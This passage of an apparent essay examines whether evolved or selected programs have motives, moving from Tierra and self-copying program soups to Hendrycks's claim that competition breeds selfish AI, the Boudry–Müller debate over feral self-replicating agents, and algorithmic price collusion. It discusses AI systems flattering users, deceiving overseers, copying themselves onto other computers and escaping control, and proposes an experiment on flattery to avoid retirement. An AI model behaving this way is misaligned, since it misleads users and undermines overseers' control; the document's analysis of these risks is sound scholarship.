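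That left a population of close relatives, which a 61-instruction type came to dominate. Programs of this type could copy themselves only beside others like them, because control had to pass through the end of one program to reach the beginning of the next. Eventually 27-instruction programs appeared between these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

### Copiers that nobody wrote

One could trace all this back to Ray's own aims, just as a thermostat's goal belongs to whoever set the dial, because he wanted a program that copied itself and wrote one. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) is a useful comparison because its experiments started without a hand-written ancestor.

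They started with a soup of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The language extended Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and cut it in two again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. The system never added or removed programs, or measured their fitness.

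In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than one full of random bytes. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. In runs of only 128 rounds, takeovers occurred in just 3 of 1,000, although a self-copier that the researchers planted took over in 22 percent of runs that short. They concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs rewrite one another, not because of lucky starting bytes or random mutations.

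Two members of the team have since helped to revise that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises most self-copiers as soon as they appear, without waiting for a takeover. On average, the interacting soup produced its first self-copier after about 5 million tested programs, while generating completely random programs took about 29 million. But when the researchers made each byte equally likely to be an instruction or not, random generation needed only 450,000 programs, and a small further adjustment cut this to 94,000. With a suitable mix of bytes, then, random generation produces self-copiers at least as easily as interaction does. This fits earlier work by John Koza, who found self-copying programs in another language by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

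Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a self-copier spreads only by overwriting other programs. So luck can produce the first copier, and selection then fills the soup with its copies. An observer who arrived after the takeover and saw one program occupying nearly all the memory could easily think that something had planned it.

In some languages, self-copiers do not seem to emerge on their own. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none after billions of runs in SUBLEQ, which has only one kind of instruction. The shortest one they wrote by hand was 60 bytes long. When they planted a self-copier in the soup, it often took over quickly. They suspect that the length of the simplest possible copier strongly influences whether one will emerge, although they do not expect it to be the only factor.

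### What "the parasite wants memory" adds

Ray himself writes that the creatures "discover each other and invent their own games", and it is hard to describe Tierra for long without such language. We can test this language on the 45-instruction parasite.

If we suppose that the parasite wants memory, we correctly predict that it will spread among ancestors. But a thief who wants to enter a house will try the window if the door is bolted, whereas a parasite with no host in range has no other method. It repeats the failed search until the reaper removes it.

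The prediction also fails when the parasite is beside a hyper-parasite. The parasite's processor then keeps filling the memory with copies of a competitor, much as the overtrained mice kept pressing a lever when pressing delayed their drink. Someone could keep the motive by saying that the parasite wants to copy itself and falsely believes that it is doing so. But this "false belief" is just the wrong location and length held in the processor. Once we know that, we can predict what happens next without mentioning the desire.

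The intentional stance saves almost no calculation with the parasite, though it saved a great deal with the chess program. The whole parasite is 45 instructions long, and anyone who has read them can predict its behaviour better than someone who imagines what it wants.

There is also no good candidate for a desire in the representational sense. The nearest thing is the length that a program calculates before it requests memory. This number represents the program's size and determines how much memory the program requests. But the program never compares having the memory with not having it, or chooses an action because it would bring in more. Lowering the rook's value changed the chess program's preferences, but when a flipped bit lowered the ancestor's measurement of its own length from 80 to 45, the ancestor produced a shorter copy with its second half missing.

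We might attribute a motive to the whole line of parasites instead of to any one of them, but this wouldn't help us predict when the line will succeed. Someone who took this view might have predicted that parasites would get past the resistance of the 79-instruction programs, and in some runs they did. Ray also saw resistant programs dominate for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. We can explain both outcomes without a motive, since a parasite that gets past the resistance will spread if random changes happen to produce one.

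### Reasons that nobody has

The hyper-parasite measures itself again after every copy, whereas the ancestor does so only once. The extra measurement takes processor time, but it causes a parasite that runs the hyper-parasite's code to start copying the hyper-parasite instead of itself. That is a good reason for the program to contain the step, but nothing in the program represents that reason. Ray did not design the step and worked out the reason afterwards.

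Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. One of his examples is the cuckoo chick, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest soon after hatching. The reason is that it will then get all the food its foster parents bring, but we need not assume the chick knows this. Dennett says "Mother Nature" recognised such reasons, by which he means that nobody did. Rouse's *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* summarises a later version of the view, in which organisms have reasons for what they do even though they cannot represent those reasons to themselves or offer them to others.

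Some readers suspect that Dennett is inventing mysterious entities. He replies that asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists to calculate them, and that evolution likewise uncovered reasons before anyone could state them. A critic can accept that these reasons aren't mysterious and still find them redundant. Once we have said that programs with the extra measurement got copied more often, and described how, it isn't obvious what we add by saying that there was a reason for it.

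von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances*, presses a related point against Dennett's claim that we can fully understand natural selection only by taking the intentional stance towards it. He agrees that describing evolution purely in physical terms would miss real patterns, but he argues that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs do no work in the explanation, because she simply does what she "desires". If he is right, selection has no motives in the sense used here, since a motive explains an action only together with beliefs.

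Free-floating rationales are still useful to anyone trying to understand unfamiliar code. If a step uses processor time and persists for many generations, it is probably doing something, and asking what it is good for is a sensible way to find out what. But a program doesn't respond to its free-floating rationale the way a person responds to a reason. A householder who fits an alarm because of burglars may stop setting it if he learns that they have all left the country. The hyper-parasites' code doesn't check whether parasites are present, so a hyper-parasite keeps measuring itself after every copy even when the parasites have gone. The step will disappear only if random changes remove it and the programs without it do better.

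### Functions and lucky benefits

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams warned his colleagues against treating every benefit of a trait as its function, since we can find some benefit in almost any trait if we look hard enough. He imagined a fox walking through deep snow to a henhouse. Its feet flatten the snow and make the next trip easier, which might save its life in a hard winter. But foxes' feet evolved for walking and running. We should call the path a lucky benefit unless there is evidence that selection also shaped their feet for packing snow.

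Parasites in Tierra also had a benefit of this kind, since they helped preserve diversity. Ray ran a community of self-copying programs of 20 different lengths, without mutation, for 30 million instructions, and only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's. Under Williams's distinction, we can't say that parasites are there to preserve diversity without evidence that they spread because they preserved it. As far as we know, they spread because they copied themselves quickly.

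The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping is their function. Likewise, today's hyper-parasite has its extra measurement step because the step diverted parasites' processors for its predecessors, so diverting those processors is the step's function.

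On this account, a self-copier that appears by chance among random bytes has no functions, because none of its parts is there as a result of what it does. Oddly, its thousandth descendant may have several functions even if the two programs are identical byte for byte, so someone who saw only the code could not tell which one had functions.

Christopher Boorse objected that Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. Suppose a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak, so the formula makes releasing gas the leak's function, though nobody thinks it is. Many philosophers have responded by requiring that selection favoured the trait over alternatives, which excludes leaks because they don't copy themselves. Tierra meets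 this requirement, since its programs copy themselves and variants compete.

A function of this sort depends on what earlier copies of the trait did, and nothing in the present program has to represent it. A motive, by contrast, is a state of the system at the time it acts. The thief wants the tools now, even if no thief has ever succeeded in stealing any. Functions of this sort are easy to mistake for motives because both explain why something happens by mentioning a result.

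### The dispute over selfish genes

Biologists and philosophers had already debated the use of such language about genes. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection favours genes that get copies of themselves into later generations, and that this "selfishness" best explains animal behaviour, whether selfish or altruistic.

Mary Midgley (1979), in *Gene-juggling*, replied that "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". She accepted some metaphors in science, and regarded a scientific model as a carefully pruned metaphor. Biologists, for example, talk about mechanisms in the body without implying that somebody built them. Everyone would agree that talk of selfish genes should likewise not imply conscious motive. But she accused Dawkins of disowning that implication from time to time and then relying on it anyway,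 as when he wrote that the gene leaps from body to body "for its own ends". She argued that without it he could not get from the claim that genes are selfish to the claim that people are.

Midgley thought the word "competition" misled people in much the same way. Because we call it competition when many creatures are born and few survive for long, we tend to imagine that the creatures feel competitive. Most of them have no idea that they have rivals. A robin that drives off an intruder "just wants the place clear", and does not weigh the other bird's claims or foresee that it may starve.

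Dawkins answered in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that he had not been discussing emotions and did not mean "selfish" even as a metaphor. He had defined the word by the effects of behaviour. Behaviour is selfish if it raises the survival chances of whatever does it at another's expense, and altruistic if it does the opposite. By this definition, an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than would be best for it and so let more light reach its neighbours. He denied believing that people are fundamentally selfish and said he disapproved of egoism.

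He gave the example of large fish that let small cleaner fish pick parasites from their mouths and then leave uneaten. Sparing the cleaner benefits the large fish, which can return to the same place and be cleaned by it again. The biologist calculates this benefit, but the fish do not need to, because natural selection favours fish that behave this way whether or not they understand why it helps them.

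*Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* defends Dawkins, pointing out that his book expressly set aside the psychology of motives. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for her impatient tone but kept her basic objections.

Dawkins was entitled to his definition, and it fits Tierra. The 45-instruction parasite is selfish by that definition because it raises its own chances of being copied at the ancestor's expense. But the word then only describes an effect, so saying that the parasite took the memory because it was selfish is circular. Midgley's warning matters here, because a reader who hears "selfish" will tend to expect the other traits of selfish people, such as responding to threats or bribes.

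They also disagreed about genetics, and here Tierra supports Dawkins. Midgley objected that genes always work together, so it makes no sense to credit a piece of behaviour to one of them. Dawkins replied that a gene "for" something is only one that makes a difference compared with its alternatives. Changing one word in a recipe may change the whole cake, though no particular crumb corresponds to that word. In Tierra, flipping one bit turns an 80-instruction program into a parasite, even though the bit belongs to an instruction that performs no operation and serves only as part of a marker.

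### When an evolved thing counts as an agent

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) asks when biologists are justified in treating evolved things as agents. He distinguishes this from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses between designs, as people do when they talk about Mother Nature. His main test is unity of purpose, which requires that a thing's evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal, such as survival and reproduction. Most animals largely pass. An animal fails to the extent that its parts have evolved to work against one another. For example, some genes get into more than their fair share of the sperm even when this harms the animal that carries them.

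The ancestor seems to pass, since everything in it contributes to copying, although Ray designed it that way and it did not evolve. A hyper-parasite passes because the changes that evolved in it also lead to more copies of it. A row of 61-instruction programs is a harder case. Each program needs its neighbours to copy itself, which gives some reason to treat the row as a single agent. But a 27-instruction program can settle in the row and multiply by capturing control from the others, and then the parts no longer all serve one goal.

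Even clearly passing Okasha's test doesn't show that a program has a motive. It justifies a biologist in asking what each part of the program is for and in expecting the answers to fit together, but it doesn't show that the program represents the goal. The hyper-parasite's parts serve a single goal, yet it can do only what its instructions spell out. The test is helpful mainly because a system can fail it. It would be hard to show that the parts of a swamp or a stock exchange evolved to serve one goal, though anyone can say that either one "wants" something.

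### The four questions

The programs compete for memory and processor time, but only other programs in the simulation lose out, because Ray had set aside a fixed block of memory for it. On a shared network, the same kind of contest could take resources from people outside it, a risk Ray recognised when he kept his programs off real machines.

Blind selection produced the winners, so by the definitions used here they are accidentally successful optimisers. The ancestor is a partial exception because Ray designed it to copy itself, though it does no planning of its own. Ray did not plan the parasites, and he told Messenger that he had "no idea" such a variety of types would appear.

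He did influence the results through the rule for sharing processor time, and changing that rule gives us another way to test a supposed motive. We can explain the programs' lengths better by asking which programs the current rule allows to copy themselves fastest than by supposing that they want to be small. Small parasites multiplied when the rule favoured short programs, but in one run with a rule that favoured long programs, programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions. Under a neutral rule, lengths stayed in the 80s for at least 178 million instructions and then jumped to between about 400 and 800. Asking what allows a program to copy itself also shows how to stop a parasite. It can't be deterred, but it couldn't copy itself if programs could no longer run one another's code.

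Winning does not seem to be good for a program in Tierra. It has no feelings and no desires that memory could satisfy, so it gains nothing under either theory of welfare that might apply to a machine. More memory helps the parasite only as rain helps a weed grow. Someone who thinks that replication alone gives a thing interests will disagree, but would presumably have to say that an AI model also has interests if a company copies it because it sells.

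## The market for AI models: does commercial competition breed selfish systems?

Companies keep and copy the AI models that sell, and retire those that don't. Unlike in Tierra, where nobody chose which programs to copy, developers decide what to train and customers decide what to buy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the outcome may still be much the same. He expects competition to favour AI systems that spread at people's expense, even if some developers try hard to build better ones.

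### Two premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Dan Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin to argue that natural selection applies to AI. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI models differ because an army, a company and a person who needs an assistant want different things from them. New models resemble old ones because developers build on what they have, and even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds that rival companies imitate the most successful systems.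 Some models also plainly spread faster than others.

Technologies can spread or die out without anything like birth. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable, users left it, and Microsoft released the final version in 2022. Chrome's underlying technology has spread even to a competing product, Microsoft's newer browser, Edge.

Meeting Lewontin's conditions shows that selection is present, but not that it dominates. To argue that it dominates, Hendrycks tells a story that he labels speculative. In it, companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because these are cheaper and faster than people. After months without a mistake, the companies stop checking the results. Later, AI systems develop their own successors, and the original designers' intentions have less influence with each generation. Companies that refuse to take part lose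 to those that do.

Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish systems starts with animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers will then mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among them. Hendrycks expects something similar in AI. A company is more likely to keep a system that its daily work depends on than one it can easily switch off. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break the law, so it will sometimes do better. Selection can also favour kindness, such as towards relatives or towards partners who return favours, but he argues that these exceptions won't protect people from systems that no longer depend on them.

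Hendrycks, like Dawkins, defines selfishness by its effects. He counts a system as selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, and he says that an AI that takes over someone's job often does this. By that standard the washing machine was selfish too, since its design spread partly by putting laundresses out of work. If the claim that competition breeds selfish AI means only this, it is easy to accept and not very alarming.

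Hendrycks's definition of selfishness leaves motives out, but he concludes that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". That doesn't follow from the definition, since an AI system could put thousands of people out of work because it is willing to help whoever asks. Midgley accused Dawkins of the same mistake. Elsewhere, Hendrycks does distinguish selfish behavior from selfish intent. He warns that the problem becomes especially hazardous if AI systems intend to act selfishly, because they could then plan against attempts to stop them, whereas radiation from a damaged reactor isn't trying to spread.

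### How a small advantage takes over

Even weak selection can transform a market, as an invented example shows. Suppose that customers use 1,000 models, and that 100 of these flatter their users a little. In each round, customers keep 50 percent of the ordinary models and 55 percent of the flatterers. After the first round, 450 ordinary models and 55 flatterers remain. Developers then replace the discarded models with copies of the survivors, in the same proportions, which raises the flatterers' share from 10 percent to 10.9 percent.

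If p is the flatterers' share of the market before a round, their share afterwards is 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p). The ratio of flatterers to other models starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a tenth each round, so the flatterers pass half of the market once 1.1ⁿ exceeds 9, where n is the number of rounds. This happens in round 24, when 1.1ⁿ rises from 8.95 to 9.85 and the flatterers reach 52 percent of the market. After 48 rounds they have more than 91 percent.

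Flattering models can spread through the market without anyone aiming for that result. Customers may notice only that some models are pleasant to work with, and developers may copy whichever models customers keep. The flattering models need not have any internal representation of the market.

How fast the flatterers spread depends on the size of their advantage and the length of a round. With an advantage of 1.01 instead of 1.1, they would need 221 rounds to pass half. If a round lasts a week, 24 rounds take less than six months, but if it lasts six months, the time between major releases, they take twelve years. Whether flatterers spread or decline depends on what customers like. If customers kept them at only 0.9 times the rate of other models, fewer than 1 percent of models would flatter after 24 rounds. So the arithmetic supports the claim that selection can change a market without anyone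 planning it, but not the claim that selection favours selfish traits.

Developers can also change a model between rounds. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, divides the change in a trait's average into two parts. One part comes from variants spreading at different rates, and the other from successors differing from their predecessors. The example has so far assumed exact copies, which leaves out the second part. Suppose that at the end of each round developers retrain one flatterer in ten until it stops flattering. In the first round, the customers' choices raise the flatterers' share to 10.9 percent and the retraining lowers it to 9.8. Customers still favour flatterers in every later round, but the share keeps falling because developers remove the trait faster than customers spread it.

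### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that Hendrycks infers too much from Lewontin's conditions. They accept that AI development can meet these conditions, but point out that they are minimal. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which places populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. Some populations are textbook cases, and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but hardly vary, and empires are marginal because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

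AI models are some way from the textbook case on several of these dimensions. Much of the variation in animals comes from random mutation, as it did in Tierra, but engineers may introduce most changes to a model deliberately. Engineers can also replace a whole design, while animals mostly change by small steps. An animal inherits its traits mainly from its parents, but AI developers borrow freely from one another, and Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens as lines of descent mix. This last point is weaker if the worry is about a trait rather than a lineage. If every developer copied a rival's flattering style because it was popular, flattery would take over much sooner than in 24 rounds.

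Another dimension is how far success depends on a variant's own features. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, so its popularity was poor evidence of its quality. An AI model may likewise spread because its maker already supplies the customer's office software. That success would be due to luck rather than the model's own features, and copying the model into another company's product wouldn't reproduce the success.

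Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and people choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this with the domestication of animals. Human Progress defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction humans control. Harsh selection doesn't have to produce aggressive animals, since breeders usually get rid of dogs that attack people. Breeders have also bred some dogs for aggression towards other animals, which shows how much the result depends on what breeders want.

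Boudry and Friederich argue that companies are breeding AI models to be obedient and helpful because customers and regulators ask for this. They agree with Hendrycks that very capable AI systems could become dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive.

The comparison with domestication rebuts the claim that competition as such breeds selfishness, but it is less reassuring about traits the breeder can't see. Like the rice farmers whose weeding favoured the purple weeds, a developer who retrains only the models she can detect flattering users may let subtler flattery spread. Somebody still chooses which models to copy, so the selection isn't blind, but a customer who renews a model because it seems helpful also keeps its flattery without having chosen it.

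### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use could evolve, and suggest that such systems may emerge soon. In their breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment while human control erodes. They say that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs, as happened in Tierra.

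Both sides therefore draw nearly the same line but disagree about how close current methods are to crossing it. One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves programs by evolution. It picks a program from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on coding tasks. Müller and his co-authors see such methods as moving gradually towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people set the coding tests and that success on them largely determines which programs have offspring. That makes it a breeder scenario, even though no person picks each winner.

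The biologists' main objection to the comparison with domestication is that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which didn't affect whether farmers could control them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, developers will instead select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help the systems deceive people and escape. Boudry answers that developers have spent decades making chess computers cleverer without making them harder to control. Chess computers are a poor comparison because a chess program can't represent being unplugged, however deeply it searches. A more capable general agent may well have a better model of the people who supervise it. That doesn't give it a reason to escape, but it removes the limitation that makes the chess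 program safe.

They also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its internal numbers. The biologists think this looks more like ecology than farming. In their view, even if developers select for docility, online platforms may select for whatever holds users' attention, and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry replies that this is breeding by many breeders, which is how most crops and dogs came about, and that breeders with different tastes should produce different results. The answer depends on how much their tastes differ. The customers in the flattery example decided separately but shared a weakness, so they moved the whole market in one direction.

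Boudry accepts that people may breed AI systems for harmful purposes, much as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes. But he thinks calling such systems selfish adds nothing, since the harm comes from human motives such as profit. It would be like saying poodles' genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs. His argument holds when the breeder wants the trait. But human motives don't fully explain the spread of flattery that neither the seller nor the buyer has noticed, since nobody selected for it deliberately. Even then, we can explain its spread by what customers respond to, without attributing a motive to the models.

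Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism in PNAS as *Domesticated, not feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that as AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour alone, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They add that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it arises through evolution or training. They also cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, breaking into other computers to do so. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could allow an ecosystem to begin.

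Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that breeders will have to judge by behaviour, but notes that they did so for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. The same is true of the rice farmers, and it didn't protect their fields. The experiments on self-copying are stronger evidence than any comparison with animals, because breeding requires the breeder to control reproduction. But they show only an ability. A system that copies itself in a test may do so because the task led it to, and this need not produce a population of competing descendants.

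Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle doesn't account for the harm of going without a technology, and cites the opposition to nuclear power and to rice engineered to supply vitamin A. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, which is the most dangerous case.

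Such agents would be hard to control once released. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour the variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which tame AI systems help hunt down the feral ones.

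There is a large middle ground between the two scenarios, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't do much with the distinction until it can be measured. They propose assessing how capable a system is of evolving, including the software around the model. For a company's models, it would be useful to know who can copy them, how much a new version inherits from the last, and whether the people choosing between versions can detect the traits they want to avoid.

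### Does a model have a stake in being copied?

Boudry has another reason for doubting that models want things. He says that genes have interests, although they have no minds, because what a gene does affects how many copies of it exist later. A moth whose wing markings fool birds doesn't know it is deceiving them, but its genes benefit. He says a language model in use has no such interest, because its future copying doesn't depend on how well it deceives anybody. He thinks its remarks only appear deceptive and are a continuation of the kind of story it is in.

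He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler in support. Drexler begins his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which Henson (2025) forwarded to a mailing list, with the idea that evolved creatures have shaped all our intuitions about intelligence. He argues that selection in machine learning acts on a model's internal numbers, its design and the training procedure, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". An animal survives or dies as a whole, so selection can give it drives to protect itself. Drexler adds that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for one brief task, so there is no lasting individual for such a drive to protect.

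This describes training well. The usual method repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers, with no rival copies struggling to survive. But after training, customers and developers judge whole products. Suppose a company sees that customers stay with a flattering model, builds the next model from it and retires a franker one. If the new model inherits the flattery, the flattery has helped cause its own spread, which is the kind of feedback loop Boudry describes.

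In his earlier essay, Boudry himself says that deception seems to harm a model's fitness, because developers respond by retraining models and selecting against deception in later releases. If so, a model's future copying does depend on whether it deceives people, or at least on whether they find out. He could reply that a single conversation doesn't change the model's weights. But fooling a bird doesn't change a moth's genes either, and in both cases successful deception affects how many copies of those weights or genes exist later.

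It is less clear whose interest the loop would serve. Boudry asks for a cohesive agent whose survival is at stake, and a model is a poor candidate. Copying its file to another computer preserves it exactly, but retraining changes the file even if the product keeps its name. If developers delete the file and train a new model by the same recipe, the flattery may return. So the loop can preserve a trait or a recipe while the model that flattered the customer disappears. The moth also dies, even if its genes survive. But if we locate the moth's interests in its genes, we should locate the interests the loop serves in the training recipe, and it would be odd to say that a recipe wants customers.

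Such a loop isn't enough for a motive. The parasites in Tierra had one, and so does a chess program's evaluation function if developers keep the versions that win. A motive doesn't require a loop either. A mule is almost always sterile, so nothing it does will lead to more mules like it, but it still wants hay. Boudry could say that the mule has desires because selection shaped its ancestors. But then whether a system has desires depends on its history, and a language model also has a history, in its training. The fact that nothing is at stake for the model after release would no longer settle whether it has motives.

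Boudry also argues that the word "goal" means different things for evolved creatures and digital systems. Evolved creatures have fixed drives that persist across situations and accompany a deep impulse to stay alive. Digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context, and a language model will sit idle forever if nobody prompts it. This is a good reason to doubt that today's models have a general drive to survive or dominate, but a weaker reason to think they want nothing. A chess program also sits idle between games, and it still has a state that ranks keeping its rook above losing it.

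The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, defends talk of AI drives as useful and predictive. Séb Krier of Google had objected that one of its scenarios assumes AI will come as a unified entity with drives of its own. The group replied that its scenario contained many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this misses the point, because Krier was asking whether any one system's goals are coherent enough for us to treat it as a single agent. Experiments can partly answer that question. If a supposed goal predicts what a model does in one task but not in the next, then "it wants to win customers" is a poor summary of its behaviour, even if it describes the sales figures well.

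### Firms, buyers and models

Firms compete for customers, revenue, and the computing power that revenue buys. When one model wins, rival firms lose sales, and some people may lose their jobs to it. In the flattery example, customers also lose because they get worse advice. We can't infer anyone's motives from these losses.

The firm is the strongest candidate for having a motive. Its managers set targets, compare products and change their plans when something stops making money. If regulators fined companies for flattery, a firm that had been using flattery to make money would have a reason to retrain its models, and we could predict that it probably would. Such a firm is a deliberately successful optimiser. A firm that doesn't know why its customers keep renewing still pursues revenue deliberately, but it spreads flattery by accident.

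The buyers have motives, but perhaps none of them wants a market full of flattering models. Each wants help with her own work, and together their choices produce such a market, much as drivers produce a traffic jam. If buyers learned which models flatter, those who wanted good advice would switch and those who enjoyed the praise would stay, which would reveal their motives.

The model's success in the market is accidental in the sense used here, since selection and trained habit are enough to explain it. The model could still have aims within a task, such as fixing a fault in a customer's software, or an aim of staying in use, which training could in principle produce.

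An experimenter could test whether a model flatters users in order to stay in use by changing what keeps it in use. Suppose the model reads in its working files that the company now retires models that flatter. If it can connect this with its own behaviour, a model that flattered to stay in use should become franker at once, while one that flattered out of habit would carry on until developers retrained it. Becoming franker wouldn't prove the aim, because a model that tries to please might take the file as a hint about what its user wants. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter could have the user ask openly for praise while the model still reads that praise leads to retirement. Even then, a model that withheld praise might be putting the company's wishes above the user's, so the experimenter would also need a version in which the company asks for praise but an outside body retires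 the models that give it.

The answer would affect what people could do about the flattery. Fines can influence firms and better information can influence buyers, but a threat to withdraw a model can influence the model only if it represents the threat and prefers to avoid withdrawal. Retraining can change the model whether or not it does.

If a model wanted to stay in use, keeping it in use could be good for it on a desire-based theory of welfare. Commercial success alone doesn't show that a model has this desire, or that customers benefit it by keeping it running. On Boudry's account of interests, success might still benefit whatever the market copies, but only in the sense that the markings on a moth's wings benefit the moth's genes.

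## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

A pricing program can learn from experience how much to charge customers, and so get more money out of them. Two rival shops usually earn more if both keep their prices high, but in most countries their owners would break the law by agreeing to do so. Pricing programs can arrive at high prices without any agreement, and then it is hard to say whether anyone, or anything, was trying to overcharge customers.

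*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high. It cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

### A table of prices and profits

In the experiment, two firms sell similar products, and each has a program that sets its price in every round. To express the figures in dollars, suppose a unit costs $1 to make and there are 100 potential customers. In the competitive outcome, each firm charges whatever is best for it given the other's price, so both charge $1.47 and earn about $22 a round. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92 and earn about $34 a round from each. But if two separate firms charged $1.92, either could earn more in a round by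 undercutting the other. If one dropped its price to $1.66 and the other didn't change its price, the first would earn about $41 in that round and the other about $20.

Each program uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores experience in a table. The rows are situations, which here means the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last round. The columns are the prices that the program can charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit that will follow from charging price a in situation s, with later profits counting for less. After each round, the program changes only the entry it has just used:

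new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the row for that situation. The new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a fresh estimate, and the learning rate α is the weight on the fresh estimate. The discount factor δ is the value of a dollar in the next round relative to a dollar now, and it is 0.95 in the main experiment.

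An invented example shows how this rule can teach a program not to undercut. Suppose both programs have been charging $1.92, and one program's entry for staying there is 675, the value of earning $33.75 a round forever at this discount. Its entry for cutting the price to $1.66 is 700, so it cuts. It earns $41, but the rival then lowers its own price, and the best entry in the new situation is only 600. The new estimate for cutting is 41 + 0.95 × 600 = 611. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry for cutting falls from 700 to about 687. If the same thing happens twice more and nothing else changes, the entry falls to about 666. That is below 675, so the program stops cutting, although its table doesn't record why cutting paid badly.

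Programs also have to try prices with low entries in the table, because otherwise wrong entries might never be corrected. They choose prices at random at first, then more and more often choose the price with the highest entry. The researchers treated a pair as settled when neither program's best price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average. The programs started with no information about the market and could communicate only through their prices.

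To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues defined the profit gain as

Δ = (achieved profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 percent means full competition, and a gain of 100 percent means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. In the dollar version, two firms earning $28 each would have a gain of about 50 percent. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of exploration, and the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across all of them. In the combination they studied most closely, the average gain was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

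### Forcing one program to cheat

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing anyone who undercuts, so high prices alone don't prove it. To test whether the programs did this, the researchers let each pair settle and then forced one program to cut its price for a single round, while the other kept using its own table.

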